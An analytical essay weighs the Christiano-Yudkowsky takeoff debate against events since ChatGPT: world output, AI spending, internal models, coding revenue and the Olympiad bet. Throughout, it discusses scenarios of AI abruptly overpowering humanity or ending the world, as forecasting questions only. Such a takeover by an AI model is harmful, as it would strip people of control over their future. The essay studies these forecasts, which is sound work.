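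The public would still know something about unreleased models. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone following the news knows that stronger models exist. In 2022, few people suspected that GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-3, but anyone with access to OpenAI's developer interface could have checked. Nobody outside the companies can test how an internal model would affect their own job or computer network.

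Christiano argued that holding back can slow progress for a while, because people who underestimate AI invest less in it. Internal use also removes this one benefit. A company that uses its best model for research doesn't underestimate AI and need not slow down, so outsiders would lose the warning without gaining any time.

Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had already written in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment, such as helping malicious users, came to outweigh the benefits.

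Some insiders favour a compromise in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would see some of what the models can do, but only in the areas the companies chose. The authorities could learn more through independent audits and government access to information about training, both of which OpenAI called for in 2023, without dangerous abilities being given to everyone. But these methods work only if somebody can measure what the models can do, and Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

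## Which predictions the episode tested

ChatGPT's release tested hardly any of the two camps' formal predictions about takeoff. It bears more directly on passing remarks Christiano and Yudkowsky made in 2021 about chatbots, coding tools and language models.

An episode tests a prediction only if the two camps gave its outcome different probabilities beforehand. If both had put a 90 percent chance on ordinary economic growth in 2023, ordinary growth would have left the odds between them unchanged, even though both had predicted it correctly. If one camp had said 80 percent and the other 40 percent, the same outcome would have doubled the odds in favour of the first.

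Christiano and Yudkowsky talked again a week after their debate of September 2021, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. According to the transcript, Yudkowsky proposed that both men say roughly what they expected from AI over the next three years, and that somebody check the results afterwards. A correct prediction would count for neither man if the other had endorsed it. The three years would have ended in September 2024, so the review would have covered ChatGPT's release. They began making predictions that day but wrote down few numbers.

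Yudkowsky and Christiano also both predicted the near future by extending existing trends, so they had little to disagree about there. In a comment on their first debate, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world sharply starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly, so a few ordinary years would be consistent with both.

| Who and when | Prediction | Did the episode test it? |
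|---|---|---|
| Christiano, February 2018 | World output will double over four years before it first doubles in one | No |
| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | World output will "stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly" | No |
| Christiano, February 2018 | When incredibly powerful AI arrives, "probably everyone is already freaking out" | Partly |
| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | Prototypes will be "much more advanced than whatever is currently commercializable" | Partly |
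| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI will leap ahead over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" | Only on a broad reading, and only through the years that followed |

### World output

Christiano's criterion for a continuous takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Neither doubling has happened, and output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. The criterion is a fair test of the two views because Yudkowsky directly contradicted it. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, even if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

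Growth stayed near its trend after ChatGPT, which seems to favor Yudkowsky's forecast, but only slightly, because Christiano expected the same. In early 2022 Christiano gave a 25 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2040, that is about 7 percent by the end of 2026. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of ordinary growth up to now, that outcome would be only about 1.07 times as probable on his view as on Christiano's, enough to raise someone's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50 to 52 percent. Christiano expected growth to pick up somewhat before AI became transformative, so the true ratio is a little higher, but still close to 1.

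The two men looked for an earlier point at which economic growth would distinguish their views. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before the end. Yudkowsky replied that his view did not rule this out, but that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. He expected it to be hard to achieve because world output combines so many industries that speeding up one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and because he thought regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy.

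A bet on growth is awkward because Yudkowsky could win it only when the world was about to end. In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested paying out as soon as it became clear there was no time left for four years of rapid growth. His example was a year of 50 percent growth right after a year of less than 10 percent. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, and nothing since ChatGPT has come close to triggering a payout.

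### Alarm before very powerful AI

Yudkowsky sharply disputed Christiano's expectation that the world would already be alarmed. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, when rich countries got most of their own vaccines and then didn't rush to build more vaccine factories, while the FDA continued to work slowly. He said people were frightened, in a sense, but weren't even discussing the measures an effective altruist would have taken immediately. He added that this was a general complaint about Christiano's essay, not an argument about the speed of takeoff.

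Events after ChatGPT partly matched what Yudkowsky and Christiano each expected. Within months, public letters warned of the dangers of AI, long before any AI was powerful enough to transform the economy. Meanwhile, companies raced to release competing products. But the alarm is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had never predicted calm, and Christiano had never said alarm would lead to good policy.

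One of Yudkowsky's remarks fits badly with what happened after ChatGPT. When Christiano asked what "crazy" might mean a few years before the end, Yudkowsky pictured people privately wondering whether he had been right but not saying so openly because it wasn't respectable. After ChatGPT, well-known people did say so openly. Yudkowsky may reply that he was describing a later period, and he had already said in September 2021 that he was surprised by how widely known the idea of AI causing ruin was becoming.

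Christiano's idea of a crazy world was mostly about money. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and chip makers expanding enormously, all funded largely by soaring share prices. Yudkowsky said investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

A week later Yudkowsky put numbers on this. He said that once spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to weakly suspect that Christiano was right. Spending of $10 trillion, he said, would be perhaps 20 times as probable on Christiano's view as on his own. This is one of the very few likelihood ratios that anyone recorded before ChatGPT.

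If the ratio grows by the same factor each time spending doubles, from 1 at $50 billion to 20 at $10 trillion, Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, would favour Christiano by about 5 to 1. But those commitments cover several years and many models. If only a third of the money counts as one project, the ratio falls to a little under 3 to 1. ChatGPT helped set off this spending but did not by itself pass any of Yudkowsky's thresholds.

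The evidence from spending overlaps heavily with Christiano's revenue argument, so counting both in full would count some of the same evidence twice. The 2021 transcript strengthens the revenue argument against one objection Byrnes could raise, that Christiano chose his range of revenues after ChatGPT came out. Christiano had not put the numbers on record before then, but in September 2021 he was already forecasting that the AI industry would rise to "absurd levels quite fast", and he said that slow growth would therefore be significant evidence for Yudkowsky.

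### Prototypes ahead of products

Yudkowsky expected the AI that ends the world to be a research prototype, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long that research systems would always be well ahead of those on sale. He gave the example of a company whose technology could also produce a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano did not believe in "weird powerful prototypes". He argued that if they were common, some should already have gone straight from doing nothing to doing something important.

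In November 2022, AI laboratories were only months ahead of the market. GPT-4 and a chatbot from Anthropic similar to ChatGPT existed but had not been released, and outsiders could have imagined both kinds of system. The short delays fit Christiano's view better.

In 2026, companies kept stronger models internal, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. However, he had expected commercial development and regulation to hold products back, and the companies mostly cited safety. Christiano's view also allows for some delay, as long as the internal models are better versions of those on sale and not a new kind of system.

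### A jump within weeks or hours

Yudkowsky's 2008 claim can be read in at least two ways, which differ on when to start counting the time. In an online discussion in 2025, a participant who had once worked at MIRI recalled reading it broadly, as a prediction that within days, weeks or months AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. On that reading, the four years since ChatGPT are strong evidence against the claim, because AI has done a great deal of intellectual work in that time without overpowering humanity.

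Another participant thought it was too early to call the claim a mistake. This person argued that the best available language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two language models reached gold-medal standard in the hardest school mathematics competition. If AI surpassed human comprehension within another couple of years, the change would still look very sudden. Others replied that a change over a few years would be much slower than the one Yudkowsky had described.

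On the narrow reading, takeoff begins only when an AI can improve AI about as well as human researchers can. ChatGPT could not do this, so we can't infer from its release or first years of use how long the next step will take.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was also less definite. Cotra recalled him saying that the gap between subhuman and superhuman AI might last two hours if it fell in the middle of a self-improvement loop, or a couple of years if progress was more like the scaling of AlphaGo. She pointed out that Christiano also expected roughly a couple of years. Christiano gave the two-hour case almost no chance, because he thought an AI that needed two years to improve itself that far would come years earlier. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come years earlier. Because his forecast ranged from two hours to two years, it would be hard to contradict with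 evidence from any chatbot.

### What they said about coding tools and chatbots

Their most concrete disagreement was about Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which had come out shortly before the debate. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before takeoff. He guessed that Codex's income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might bet on anything except Christiano's curve.

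Christiano was right that revenue from coding tools would grow, but his estimate was far too low. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $320 million in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $131 billion that autumn. If only 1 percent of it came from coding tools, that would be four times Christiano's figure, and the true share must be much larger, since coding agents drove the growth that began in late 2025. Yudkowsky would have won the bet, but his side covered nearly every possible future, so winning would be weak evidence for his theory.

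Yudkowsky also said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would bet on a relatively unregulated business, such as Codex or romantic chatbots. ChatGPT was a consumer chatbot, though not a romantic one, and no regulator had to approve it. OpenAI's revenue jumped after its release. Nobody else in the debate came so close to naming where a jump would occur. However, Yudkowsky gave no date or probability, and said it would be hard to persuade him to make such a bet at all.

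Christiano's remarks from the same weeks fit ChatGPT about as well. He said usefulness would go up smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". He expected romantic chatbots to spread in two stages, with technical change first and social change second. He gave a similar account of ChatGPT sixteen months later, so he did not invent that account to explain the episode away.

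Christiano also said he would not be very surprised if people had been spending $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits went from nothing to $1 billion a year. He would consider it crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (not profit) reached about $1 billion in 2023. If OpenAI's spending was on a comparable scale, the jump that followed ChatGPT was of a size Christiano had allowed for.

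Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who defended the gradual view, made a plainer prediction about revenue. Another commenter had argued that scores on a language test could not show when a language model would start to make money. Barnett replied that every product's revenue jumps when it earns its first income, and that he suspected the curve would look "pretty continuous" from then on. OpenAI's revenue then grew more than tenfold in one year and threefold in the next. This part of Barnett's defence failed, although he had not said how much unevenness he would accept.

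### What GPT-3 was missing

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views about language models came closest to a real test. Both thought that GPT-3 did not really understand what was going on, and both expected this fault to disappear before takeoff. Christiano thought larger models of the same kind would be enough, perhaps with a different training objective, while Yudkowsky expected the fix to require a big architectural innovation. In its summary of the debate, MIRI says Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI.

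ChatGPT modestly supports Christiano here. None of the changes OpenAI described was a new architecture. RLHF is a change in the training objective, a possibility Christiano had mentioned. People who had found GPT-3 incoherent found ChatGPT much less so. Anyone who had expected coherence to require a major invention should have been surprised.

Yudkowsky can still defend his prediction, because he and Christiano never agreed on what counts as a big innovation. Christiano listed several possible changes, such as letting a model look things up in a far longer text or building layers that solve optimisation problems, and Yudkowsky classed most of them as large or borderline. Christiano concluded that on this definition big changes were already arriving more than once a year. Yudkowsky replied that big changes were easy to try, but ones that worked were much rarer. He could also say that ChatGPT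 still lacked real understanding, and that the reasoning models of 2024 were the sort of step he had in mind.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about why GPT-3 had so few uses. Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations and is "economically almost worthless" because it can't handle the rest. Christiano thought GPT-3's stupidity mattered far more than the gaps in what it covered. Yudkowsky's view implies that a small fix could suddenly make a model much more valuable, while Christiano's implies that value should grow as models get smarter. ChatGPT improved on both GPT-3's base model and its behavior, so we can't tell from its success which of the two was holding GPT-3 back.

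In a further discussion that month with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra suggested a bet that ChatGPT might have settled, on how sensible people would find future language models. Yudkowsky was willing in principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. He expected benchmark trends to continue for a while, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. He thought people's impressions of a model's intelligence would be harder to game but also much harder to measure.

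Christiano had offered a simpler bet, on the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years. The two-year bet would have come due in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Yudkowsky said he didn't think he knew numbers, and they never wrote any down. The bet was probably the best chance anyone had to use ChatGPT to test the two views.

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky wrote in Christiano and Yudkowsky that the claims about EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI if they were true. EfficientZero impressed him because it seemed to be a leap at the frontier of research, on a problem to which DeepMind had devoted substantial effort. ChatGPT made no comparable leap on the available tests, so it would not have counted against Christiano by the standard Yudkowsky applied a year earlier.

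### Kokotajlo's forecast of chatbots and hype

Daniel Kokotajlo came closer to describing the episode than either debater. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021, he imagined companies in 2022 tuning their large models to answer questions and hold conversations. The chatbots would be erratic and intellectuals would think them shallow, but people would enjoy them and pay for them. For 2023 he forecast enormous hype, arguments over whether the models really understood anything, and heavy investment in start-ups whose products mostly did not work yet.

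Most of this happened, and Kokotajlo had the product, the year and the mood about right. He did not forecast that one free website would reach 100 million people in two months, and the chatbots he described for 2022 sound more like popular toys than the start of a race between companies. But his success counts against the idea that nobody could have foreseen the public's reaction from the state of the technology, and it supports Christiano's claim that anyone who followed language models closely could have expected ChatGPT.

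The success of Kokotajlo's chatbot forecast does not favour either camp, however. He had made it by extending trends, as Christiano would have done, but he still expected a much more abrupt change later. In the comments on the 2021 debate, he said that his position on takeoff had turned out to be pretty similar to Yudkowsky's. Both camps could therefore have endorsed the forecast, and under the rule that Yudkowsky proposed, its success would count for neither.

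### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did record one disagreement in numbers. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would reach gold-medal standard, under the contestants' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano first said a win in 2024 would be surprising at about the 1 percent level. After looking through past papers, he settled on an 8 percent chance of a gold by 2025, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four problems, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy year. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more and did not refine the figure.

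In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The OpenAI model and a Google model solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result, which meant Yudkowsky had won their bet.

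Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in his favour. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. One commenter thought even a factor of two was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

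He had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. The second change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, slightly more than the bet implies. He reasoned that a win would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". The medal is therefore evidence in the wider dispute, and it offsets part of the support the continuous camp gained from revenue.

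Christiano also gave reasons not to put too much weight on it. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his view allows for jumps in neglected fields. Mathematics contests also have little economic importance, and he and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods.

The result also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly harder set, the same models would have missed the medal. Both failed the sixth problem, which is consistent with the 4 percent chance Christiano gave AI of solving the hardest one.

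Progress in mathematics also bears on an older disagreement about how quickly AI passes through the human range. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to move through that range slowly on many tasks, while Yudkowsky expected the passage to keep getting shorter. Christiano did say, though, that going from a typical high-school student to an Olympiad medallist would take years rather than decades. By Patel's account, models barely coped with school competitions in 2024 and won gold in 2025. That is faster than Christiano's remarks suggest, but much slower than the few days that the most abrupt scenarios require.

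None of this tested ChatGPT. The models that won gold came more than two and a half years later and could reason at length before answering, which the original ChatGPT could not. ChatGPT may have hastened the result by bringing money into the field, but the bet would have meant the same if OpenAI had never released a public chatbot.

### A score from 2025, and the objection to keeping score

In the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 claim, one participant reread part of the 2021 debate transcript and judged Christiano mildly ahead. Christiano had predicted more revenue, investment and practical impact before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The participant judged that Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet. They found the comparison hard to make because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

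The same reader thought Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips, but treated this as an aside. Christiano had predicted that competitors would drive down Nvidia's high prices and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had remarked at the time that Nvidia's large and lasting lead did not look like the world Christiano described. The mistake deserves a little more weight, because Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff relies on rivals catching up quickly wherever there is money to be made, and in the most profitable part of the industry they were slower than he expected.

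Others in the discussion objected to scoring the debate at all. One pointed out that Christiano had defined a slow takeoff by doublings of world output, and that no such doubling had occurred. Takeoff in that sense had not begun, so people had not had much chance to observe its speed. A second participant answered that takeoff probably had begun, under conditions that nobody had modelled. AI had turned out to be better than most people in some areas and much worse in others, and it was already speeding up programming and mathematics.

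The first participant replied that this would help Yudkowsky more than Christiano. Christiano had predicted that weaker systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones arrived, and the world of 2025 clearly had not been transformed. Anyone who thinks that takeoff has already begun, or that superintelligence is only a few years off, is therefore describing something closer to what Christiano called a fast takeoff. Christiano can be ahead on the predictions tested so far and still be wrong about the one he cared about most, if the economy doesn't have time to double before the most powerful systems arrive.
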